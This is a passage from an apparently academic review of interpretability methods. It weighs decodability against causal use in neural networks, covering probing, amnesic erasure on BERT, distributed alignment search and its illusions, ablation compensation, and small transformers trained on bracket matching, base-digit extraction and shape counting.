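The view also has a stricter version, which drops the proxies and considers only what the downstream part D does. The following is a formalisation of the idea, and neither Harding nor de-Wit and colleagues state it this way. Two activations h and h′ encode the same thing if D treats them alike:

h ~ h′ exactly when D(h) = D(h′)

A layer then encodes a property for D if the property never differs between two inputs whose activations D treats alike.

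In the toy network, the inputs (2, 5, 4) and (1, 1, 9) both produce the output 11, so D treats their activations alike. But i + j is 7 for the first input and 2 for the second, so the layer doesn't encode i + j. It does encode the total and whether the total is odd. A linear probe on that unit could barely detect whether the total is odd, so the strict version isn't just a more demanding form of linear decodability.

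If we apply the definition to a whole network, two inputs produce equivalent activations at any given layer exactly when they produce the same final output. Every layer therefore encodes the same facts about the input, namely whatever the output reveals, so we cannot use the definition to learn how layer 3 differs from layer 12.

The way out is to choose a nearer reader than the whole of D. The layer with two bits from the exclusive-or example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the network goes on to output the exclusive-or, and that the next layer contains the neuron max(0, a + b − 1) and another that reads only a:

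| Reader | Activations it treats alike | What the layer encodes for it |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron max(0, a + b − 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Whether both bits are 1 |
| The neuron that reads only a | (0, 0) and (0, 1); (1, 0) and (1, 1) | The value of a |
| The rest of the network | (0, 0) and (1, 1); (0, 1) and (1, 0) | The exclusive-or |

All three answers are correct. What the layer encodes depends on what reads it, so the question "what does this layer encode?" can't be answered without specifying the reader.

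The equals sign is also a problem because it requires outputs to match exactly. A language model outputs a probability for every item in its vocabulary, and almost any change to an activation will alter one of those probabilities, if only in a distant decimal place. If D never gives exactly the same output for two different activations, then every difference counts and the layer encodes everything that its activations determine, which makes the strictest use-based definition equivalent to the most permissive information-based one.

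To avoid this, a researcher has to say which differences in the output matter and how large they must be. For subject number, the relevant difference might be in the balance between "is" and "are". The answer then depends on the task as well as the reader. Allowing a tolerance also means that the activations no longer fall into separate groups. If the tolerance is five percentage points, 50% matches 54% and 54% matches 58%, but 50% doesn't match 58%. It seems better to treat use as a matter of degree, as Harding does, with greater damage to the output counting as stronger evidence.

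### Whether a task is too narrow

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with Harding that a representation has to do something, but objects to tying it to a task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two points in the city. If "the model represents number" means only "the model represents number for this verb-agreement test", it explains very little beyond that test. Yetman instead requires that the state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

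The complaint is reasonable, but requiring behaviour to be "robust" makes the judgement relative again. Yetman discusses a finding that BERT used a shortcut to judge whether one sentence follows from another, treating a sentence as implying anything that can be built from its words. The shortcut works on common test sets but fails on one designed to break it. Whether BERT's behaviour counts as robust depends on which sentences it will be given, and Yetman concedes that such judgements are specific to a task and an environment.

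Harding's test can also support general claims if researchers run it on several tasks. If blurring the same information damages verb agreement, translation and question answering, each in the expected way, they have evidence of something like the map. Naming the task in the claim only stops them from generalizing from one experiment.

Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. A map that shows only the highways correctly will still serve a driver who uses only highways, so an inaccurate representation needn't lead to failure. And someone who systematically misreads an accurate map will fail every time. Harding could answer the first example by saying that the map is accurate for the driver's task, since correcting the side streets wouldn't improve the driver's performance. Yetman expects this reply and objects to it, as before, because it relies on the task. The misread map is harder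 for Harding to answer, since it shows that failure can come from how a state is read even when the state is accurate.

### Use without a definite content

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) doubts that use alone determines what a state represents. He sorts theories of content by whether they appeal to upstream information or downstream use. Theories based on information work well for perception, where a neuron can represent edges because edges make it fire, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle those concepts better but often leave it unclear which of several contents a state has. Chalmers reports that theorists increasingly combine the two approaches.

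In a well-known editing experiment, researchers located the layers of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered them so that the model output "Rome" instead. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't complete the sentence with "the Eiffel Tower". The altered state clearly affected the output, but it is much less clear whether its content was a fact about where a building stands or something closer to "after 'Eiffel Tower', talk about Rome".

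This gap is inherent in the strict version, because the relation h ~ h′ sorts activations into groups but doesn't label them. To call one group "singular subject", someone has to look at which inputs produce its activations, which is information about the upstream part.

Harding already asks for both information and use, so Chalmers opposes only the strict version of the view. The kind of evidence Chalmers favours also covers both. Researchers trained a network on moves from the board game Othello, and probes could decode from its activations which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers changed an activation so that a black piece on one square read as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The probes suggested that the activations carried information about the board, and the change in moves showed that the network used it.

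Even the combination doesn't always settle what a unit encodes. The middle unit in the toy network carries the total of the three inputs and sets the network's output. The total and the output are always equal, so no experiment on that network could show that the unit encodes "the total is 11" rather than "output 11". Harding acknowledges that her criteria do little to settle questions of this kind.

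When two candidate contents differ on some inputs, though, testing the model on those inputs will often decide between them. If someone suspects that BERT tracks a final "s" rather than grammatical number, they can test it on "children", which is plural but doesn't end in "s". A defender of use can add that decodability leaves even more candidates possible, as in the visual-cortex example from Baker and colleagues.

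### When the reader needs a reader

This view also risks a regress. If layer 12 encodes the city only because layer 13 reads it, then layer 13's activation, which is also a vector of numbers, seems to encode nothing until something else reads it. Harding's advice makes this problem more pressing. The effect of changing an early layer can be hard to interpret because so much happens before the output, so she suggests treating each following layer in turn as the downstream system.

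The regress is harmless if something can be a reader just by being affected by a signal. The current in the thermostat counts as a signal if it turns the heater on, even if the heater doesn't represent the temperature. A network also has a last layer, whose output is a word or a move that people can judge as right or wrong without decoding it further.

Researchers must still decide how far through the network a change must have an effect for a unit to count as used. Suppose someone adds a layer to the toy network that copies the i + j unit into a new unit with an output weight of zero. Changing the original unit then changes the copy but still not the output. A researcher will report that the network uses the original unit if they measure the next layer, but not if they measure the output.

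## Testing use by changing a layer's activations

A researcher can test whether later layers use the information in an activation by erasing that information and checking whether the network performs worse, or by replacing it with a different value and checking whether the output changes to match. Either test can give a false positive or a false negative, so the controls matter as much as the edit.

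### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test by erasure. They applied it to BERT, asking, for example, whether BERT uses parts of speech when it predicts words. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the part of speech from the activation.
2. Project out the directions the probe relies on, so that this probe can no longer work.
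3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Compare this with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

One round of probing is rarely enough, because a layer can hold the same information along several directions. In the toy adding network, the input (2, 5, 4) gives the activation (7, 11, 4). If the first probe copies i + j from the first unit, step 2 leaves (0, 11, 4). A second probe can still recover i + j exactly by subtracting the third unit from the second. Removing that direction as well leaves (0, 7.5, 7.5), and the network now outputs 7.5 instead of 11, because the total includes i + j and erasing i + j also damages the total. Amnesic probing therefore tests whether the output depends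 on the information being somewhere in the layer, rather than on the particular unit where a probe first found it.

The test includes random directions for comparison because deleting a large part of any activation will harm a model. If deleting random directions does as much damage as deleting the directions being tested, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the deleted information. Elazar and colleagues ran the test on BERT's last layer, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

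| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
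| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. Phrase boundaries are decodable, but BERT predicted words slightly better without them. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations, but the evidence is weak because erasing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is too few to say much about probes in general.

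Erasing part of speech also produced the kind of errors that Harding's criterion of use requires. When the experimenters hid the word that BERT had to predict, the erasure cut BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards.

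The finding about phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. Erasing information about these boundaries from some of the middle layers slightly reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words. BERT may use the information in those layers and then leave it in the residual stream.

Step 3 also stops too early if the layer encodes the information nonlinearly. In the layer with two random bits, a linear probe can't decode their exclusive-or, so the procedure would leave that information in place. Something similar may happen in BERT. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had evidently recovered most of the information. If erasing a property from an early layer does little harm, the erasure may simply have failed.

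### Swapping in a different value

An interchange intervention swaps part of one input's activation (the base) for the same part of another's (the source). If that part is a single direction v of length one, the new activation is:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

The products v·h measure how far each activation extends along v, so the formula changes the base's amount to the source's and leaves the part of the base perpendicular to v unchanged. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8), the base is (1, 0) and the source is (8, 1), the amounts along v are 0.6 and 5.6. The difference is 5, so h′ is (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4).

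Researchers seldom know the direction v in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. DAS multiplies the activation by a rotation matrix, replaces the first few coordinates with those of the source's rotated activation, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the one the hypothesis predicts and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed. Because DAS trains on the network's output, the direction it finds can differ from a probe's direction.

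DAS rotates the activations because networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also does other things. Swapping whole neurons would miss such a variable. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, explain in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that a small network trained on a nested-equality task carried out an intuitive algorithm exactly, but only in directions spread across many neurons. They score a hypothesis by its interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. The theory behind the score, causal abstraction, treats an algorithm as a simplified causal model of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability and notes that researchers have also used it to analyse weather patterns and human brains.

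In a much-studied task, GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, is given a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should predict "Mary" next. Earlier work had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to attend to the other name. Reversing the signal should therefore make the model predict "John". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to find a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 along which changing the activations made the model predict the repeated name in about 75% of test sentences.

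### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. DAS found a direction there too, and swapping the activation along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. But swapping the MLP's entire hidden activation, which includes that direction, made the preference slightly stronger.

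They show how this can happen with a network of three hidden units. An input x gives the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first unit is *disconnected*: it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is *dormant*: it stays at zero for every input, although changing it would change the output. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

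Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the disconnected unit and the dormant one, and swap from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is exactly what it would be if v carried x. But the swap worked by moving the second unit to 2, a value it never takes on real inputs. The two runs differ along v only because of the first unit, and since v also includes the second unit, the swap turned that difference into movement there. In general:

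change in output = ½ × (difference between the runs along the disconnected direction) × (response of the output to the dormant direction)

In the example, that is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4, which takes the output from 1 to 5.

A transformer's MLP can contain many such pairs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP compresses 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction they had found in the MLP, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A comparable check on the residual-stream direction lowered its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5% (above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name). They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, even though random weights haven't been trained to carry the signal.

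Dormant pathways may also explain why editing a fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, can succeed at layers where the model doesn't seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that a standard editing method is roughly equivalent to changing the activation along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits almost completely stopped working.

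### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about the geometry of distributed representations. One of their arguments applies the test for illusions to the third unit in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of x. The direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder gives an output of 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction, so by this test the genuine carrier would be an illusion too.

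By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one only 20%, which makes the test look even worse. These figures leave the remainder at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to widen the gap, but in this network it restores the full effect for both directions, so the test still doesn't identify which one carries x.

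Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial in such a small network, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the two directions. But they argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix two separate components, the MLP's hidden activation and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of sentences, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage in log-odds can be unimpressive: if a model's probability for the correct name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, it has lost half its preference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their paper that several components contribute to this signal, and that three which each shifted the log-odds by half would reverse the answer. On facts, the criticism is stronger. Makelov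 and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find some direction that produced one particular answer. (For the names task, they did test on new names and sentences.)

Swapping the whole MLP activation gives the most important result about use. The swap transfers everything the MLP normally passes on about the order of the names, yet it didn't move the model towards the wrong name at all. This could be because the MLP carries the signal along two directions that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely, since nearly every MLP between the heads that write the signal and those that read it would need such a pair. Even if Wu and colleagues are right that "illusion" is the wrong word, the effect of the MLP direction is poor evidence that GPT-2 uses it on ordinary sentences.

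### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each dimension. For small changes:

effect of swapping everything = w·Δ

effect of swapping along v = (w·v)(v·Δ)

Suppose Δ is (1, 0) and w is (0, 1). The input changes only the first dimension and the output responds only to the second, so swapping the whole activation has no effect. But swapping only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of ½, so this direction is a dormant pathway. If w is (1, 1) instead, swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1, while swapping only the component along the halfway direction has an effect of about 1.21. The effect of the whole swap is smaller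 because it also swaps the perpendicular component, which has an effect of about −0.21.

The training objective for DAS normally rewards larger effects, so DAS tends to find these in-between directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with swapping the whole activation at 18,221 sites in six small language models, where each site is a position in a sentence at one layer, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review that included "I cherished it". Swapping the whole layer-10 activation at "cherished" moved the answer 9% as far as changing the entire input did, while swapping only the DAS direction moved it 86% as far. When they froze the attention weights in later layers, the DAS effect dropped to 9%, so the direction had worked mainly by changing how later heads distributed their attention.

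Most of this excess comes from the training objective. At the last activation before the output, DAS moved the answer a median of 1.6 to 3 times as far as changing the whole input did, depending on the model. When DAS was trained to match the effect of changing the whole input, its effect came within about 3% of that target. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the effect of changing the whole activation at the same site. If that effect is about zero, a strong effect from a learned direction is not evidence that the network uses the site.

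This check takes little compute and detects the problem in the MLP case in GPT-2, but it measures only the size of an effect. In the network with three hidden units, the illusory direction and the whole activation have exactly the same effect, so the check would miss the problem.

### When removing something seems to do no harm

A network can also use a component whose removal changes nothing. Suppose two units always hold the same number and the output is the larger of the two. If both hold 6, ablating either one leaves the output at 6, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Ablating both reduces the output to 0.

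In other cases, the second copy appears only after the ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Rushing and Nanda's 2024 finding that later components partly compensate when a researcher ablates an attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. In the names task, GPT-2 Small's "backup" heads may play this role, because they act somewhat like the heads that normally copy the correct name.

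Researchers can ablate suspected copies together, or hold later components at their original values so that they can't compensate for the ablation. Testing combinations of components soon takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and there may be more than two copies. Because copies are hard to rule out, a single ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't use a component.

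### Edits that do too little or too much

So far, we have assumed that the edits do what the researcher intended. Canby, Davies and colleagues tested this assumption on BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edit should change whether BERT represents the subject, "boy", as singular or plural, without changing the represented number of "keys", the noun nearer the blank.

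To check an edit, Canby and colleagues trained separate "validation" probes on other sentences, in which the numbers of the two nouns were statistically independent. They define two scores, each between 0 and 1:

- *Completeness* is how close the validation probe's answer about the target property comes to the intended answer. After an edit from singular to plural, the probe should say "plural" with certainty. After an erasure, it should give both answers 50%.
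- *Selectivity* is how little the validation probe's answer about the other property changes. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a different measure, the gap between real and random tags.)

*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but not at all complete, so its reliability is 0.

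They compared six methods. INLP is the erasure procedure from amnesic probing, and RLACE erases the smallest set of directions it can. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of flattening it. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack make small changes to the activation until a nonlinear probe gives the new answer. The results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, were:

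| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replaces, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Replaces, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

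The erasure methods did worst. For a property with two values, a completeness of 0.33 would result if the validation probe still gave one answer a probability of about 83%. AlterRep also had the most consistent effect on behaviour. BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time before the edit, and at most settings of AlterRep it almost always chose the wrong one.

The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly before the final layers, so a linear edit in the earlier layers could miss part of what BERT uses.

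These scores may understate how well erasure works. Every English subject in these sentences is singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on an activation that encodes no grammatical number, and their outputs on erased activations may be partly arbitrary. Canby and colleagues raise this possibility, but attribute it to the idea of erasing a property rather than to any one method. Using probes to check a test of use is also circular, because a validation probe measures what a probe can still decode, which may be more or less than what BERT can use.

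### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for directions, so it assumes that a network stores its variables linearly, which the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require. A researcher could replace the rotation with a complicated nonlinear map, swap variables in the transformed space, and map the result back to an activation. This would be useful if networks store some variables nonlinearly.

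But the test then becomes too easy to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily powerful, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a powerful enough map can identify the input from its activation. It can then run the proposed algorithm on that input and return an activation that leads to the required output, so the network passes the test even though the map has done the computation.

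This is the interventional version of a probe that learns the task itself. To test a claim about a variable, researchers must describe where in the activation it is, and Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how complicated that description may be. Researchers therefore still face a choice much like choosing a decoder, which testing use was supposed to avoid because the later layers already are one. Restricting the description to directions avoids the trivial result but risks missing variables that are encoded nonlinearly.

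The restriction doesn't remove the problem completely either. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that Sutter and colleagues also observed linear maps with a higher interchange accuracy than the network's own accuracy on the task. Such a map has presumably learned some of the task itself. Testing on new examples, as Wu and colleagues recommend, detects a map that has memorised its training pairs, but not one that has learned a general shortcut. In most of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, the excess effect persisted on new examples.

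### Mattering and having a particular role

Researchers can conclude more from a sound intervention than it supports. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which means that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, which is what it does. Removing a component may not identify its role, because several accounts of that role can predict the same damage.

Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches immediately stops them from singing properly, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes partly from the sudden disruption of other circuits, so it is a poor guide to what the region contributes. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have effects and which quantities should and should not change.

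*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applies this kind of test to attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. If a head carries an instruction such as "add", moving its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should push the model towards adding.

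The most instructive case is time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where questions ask for the time some hours before or after a given time. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486 nats, so the heads mattered mainly for time. A simple classifier could also decode the type of question from the selected heads. The leading head was in the model's first layer. After ablating this head alone, Quirke found that restoring its normal activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% at the answer's tokens.

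The evidence up to this point fits a head that signals which operation the model should perform. Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, but the rise was 1.338 nats in a control where the activation came from a prompt with the same computation as the target. Impossible answers also became more likely. The head seems to carry broad information about the prompt that the model needs, but the test gave no evidence that this information includes "add".

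Quirke got similar results elsewhere. In eight representative cases, some with single heads and some with sets of heads, restoring activations at the prompt's tokens repaired most of the damage, but the operation never transferred cleanly. Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and question type, and didn't test whether MLPs carry the operation instead. He also tested a direction in Qwen's residual stream, using questions of the form (a ± b) × c. The direction separated plus from minus well, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way.

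The method may also have missed a transferable operation even if one existed. When a prompt left the task unspecified, adding a known task direction to Qwen's residual stream raised its success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the head experiments were closer to this second case. Quirke overrode an explicit instruction in a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, but only one of its three training runs had produced a compact state that he could move.

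## Small trained models in which decodability and use come apart

When a test finds no sign that a large language model uses a variable, it is hard to tell whether the model doesn't use it or the test failed to detect the use, because nobody knows in advance which steps the model should go through. Training small networks on tasks with a known solution reduces this problem. Three studies did this with nested brackets, digits in other number bases, and counting shapes. Each found decodable information that the network didn't seem to use, and the counting study also found the reverse.

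### Matching brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers to continue strings of nested brackets such as `([{}])`. Brackets must close in the reverse of the order they opened, so after `([{` the only closing bracket allowed is `}`. The *depth* is the number of brackets still open, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 after each successive bracket in `([{}])`. The *top of the stack* is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. The *distance* between two brackets is the number of steps between them in the tree of nested pairs.

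The basic models had two layers with one attention head each and were trained on 10,000 strings with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. When the opening bracket was ten or more positions back, they chose the right kind of closing bracket at least 98.2% of the time. Four models trained on harder strings, with up to 40 kinds of bracket and 18 levels, scored at least 99.8%.

After the second layer, a probe could decode the top of the stack without error. The depth probe was less accurate, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35 and the probe's squared error was larger than if it had always guessed the average, so distance was at best weakly decodable. The second layer's attention head put about 98% or more of its weight on the matching opening bracket.

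Sharma and colleagues then intervened on each signal and measured accuracy on the same distant pairs. The first three rows come from the harder models and the rest from a basic model with 64 dimensions:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 |
| Block attention to a random token | −1.4 |
| Remove the depth direction | 0 |
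| Remove 2 distance directions | 0 |
| Remove 2 random directions | −19.7 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −1.5 |
| Remove 8 random directions | −48.5 |

The models clearly depend on looking up the matching bracket. The distance directions did much less harm than random directions, so the probe had found a part of the activation that the output layer mostly doesn't use.

The negative results need more careful interpretation. Removing the residual-stream direction that decodes the top of the stack did far less damage than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the output layer reads only the residual stream, so the kind of bracket to close must be encoded there. More likely, the ablation left that information readable along other directions.

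The test could have missed a use of depth in a similar way. The probes read the stream after the second layer, when attention has already found the opening bracket, so removing their directions there mainly tests whether the output layer uses them. Removing the directions instead from the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights, reduced the weight on the matching bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. Removing 8 to 32 dimensions, as was done here, might disrupt attention whatever those dimensions held, but the result suggests that some of the information the probes decode helps direct attention.

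The accuracy measure also checks only the kind of bracket, which doesn't depend on depth. Depth matters for predicting whether the next bracket closes, since none can close at depth 0 and one must close at the maximum depth.

Removing depth information severely harms a model's predictions when the task depends on depth. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) tested a model that predicts which brackets could come next in a string. Different kinds of bracket may interleave, as in `([)]`, and a closing bracket is valid whenever a bracket of its kind is open. Removing the main direction of a depth probe from the final activations cut the share of strings with every prediction correct from 100% to nearly 0, while removing random directions had no effect.

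In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checks ablations that seem to do no harm by training a new probe on what is left, which takes little compute. In small networks that tracked bracket depth or parity (whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones), the new probe was almost always as accurate as the old one, so the ablation hadn't removed the information. On parity and a task about permutations, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 directions, one after another, reduced their accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Removing random subspaces of the same size caused a reduction of at most 4%.

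This also weakens a result in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026). In a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles, probes could decode properties such as rule violations with about 90% accuracy. Removing the directions for these properties did no more damage than removing random directions. The network may not use this information, or it may still get it from elsewhere in the activation.

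### Extracting a digit

The second study replaces information instead of removing it, and its negative result is much stronger. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The prompt gives N, B and the position D of the digit, counting from 0 on the right. The textbook formula is:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

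Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and "mod B" means taking the remainder after dividing by B.

For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313, so the digit at position 2 is 3. In the formula, 7² is 49, and 500/49 is about 10.2, which rounds down to 10. Dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3.

Three networks, trained on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of number and base they hadn't seen in training. Probes could decode the steps of the formula roughly in order. At the token for D, the last one before the answer, they decoded B^D with an R² of 1.00 in the first layer, and both the quotient N/B^D and its rounded version with an R² of 0.96 two layers later. The final digit was most decodable near the end of the network, at the positions that produce the answer, with an R² of 0.94.

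It would be natural to conclude that the D token works out 10 and passes it to the answer positions, which take the remainder. But the D token might instead pass on only "position 2", with the answer positions getting 500 and 7 from other tokens. To distinguish the two, Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer positions read from the D token with what they would have read in a different prompt, called the donor. With 500, base 7 and position 2 as the original prompt, whose answer is 3, the two accounts predict:

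| Donor prompt | Rounded quotient in the donor | Answer if the D token passes on the quotient | Answer if it passes on only the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 600, B = 7, D = 2 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| N = 500, B = 9, D = 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| N = 500, B = 7, D = 1 | 71 | 1 | 1 |

The networks behaved as in the last column. When the donor differed only in N or only in B, they gave the original answer every time. When it differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time.

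In this prompt format, only the answer positions come after the D token, so information at that token can reach the answer only through attention from those positions. A probe can decode the quotient at the D token, but as far as this test shows, the quotient there therefore has no causal effect on the answer.

The answer positions also get their information from the D token in early layers. Blocking their attention to it in the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in all layers except the first reduced accuracy to 35%. A search for a small set of attention links sufficient for the task kept about a fifth of them, and the reduced network still got 93.4% of answers right. In that network, N, B and D reach the answer positions by mostly separate routes and are combined only there.

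Darade and Thorat's experiment shows that the copy of the quotient at the D token plays no part in producing the answer. The network could still be using the textbook formula, because the answer positions may well compute 49 and 10 themselves. The experiment doesn't establish how those positions turn 500, 7 and 2 into 3.

That copy probably comes partly from the architecture and partly from training. Probes on untrained networks with random weights could already decode much of the quotient, in places nearly as well as after training. Training then added to this. B^D, for instance, was already substantially decodable in the untrained networks, and in the first layer training closed 98% of the remaining gap to a perfect R², even though the answer positions don't read B^D from that token. Darade and Thorat suggest that this happens because a transformer applies the same weights at every token,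 so a calculation that is useful at the answer positions may also run at the D token, where its result isn't needed.

### Counting shapes

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the classifier computes its answer from that token. They fine-tuned a 12-layer model on images of one to ten squares and rectangles until it counted them perfectly, including on test images.

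They then patched activations between pairs of images, such as one with shapes A and B and one with only A. As expected, moving B's token into the one-shape image in an early layer changed the answer from 1 to 2. Moving A's token in the middle layers had the same effect, even though A was already in both images. By then, A's token must have held information about the rest of the picture.

Linear probes trained to read the total count gave almost the opposite picture:

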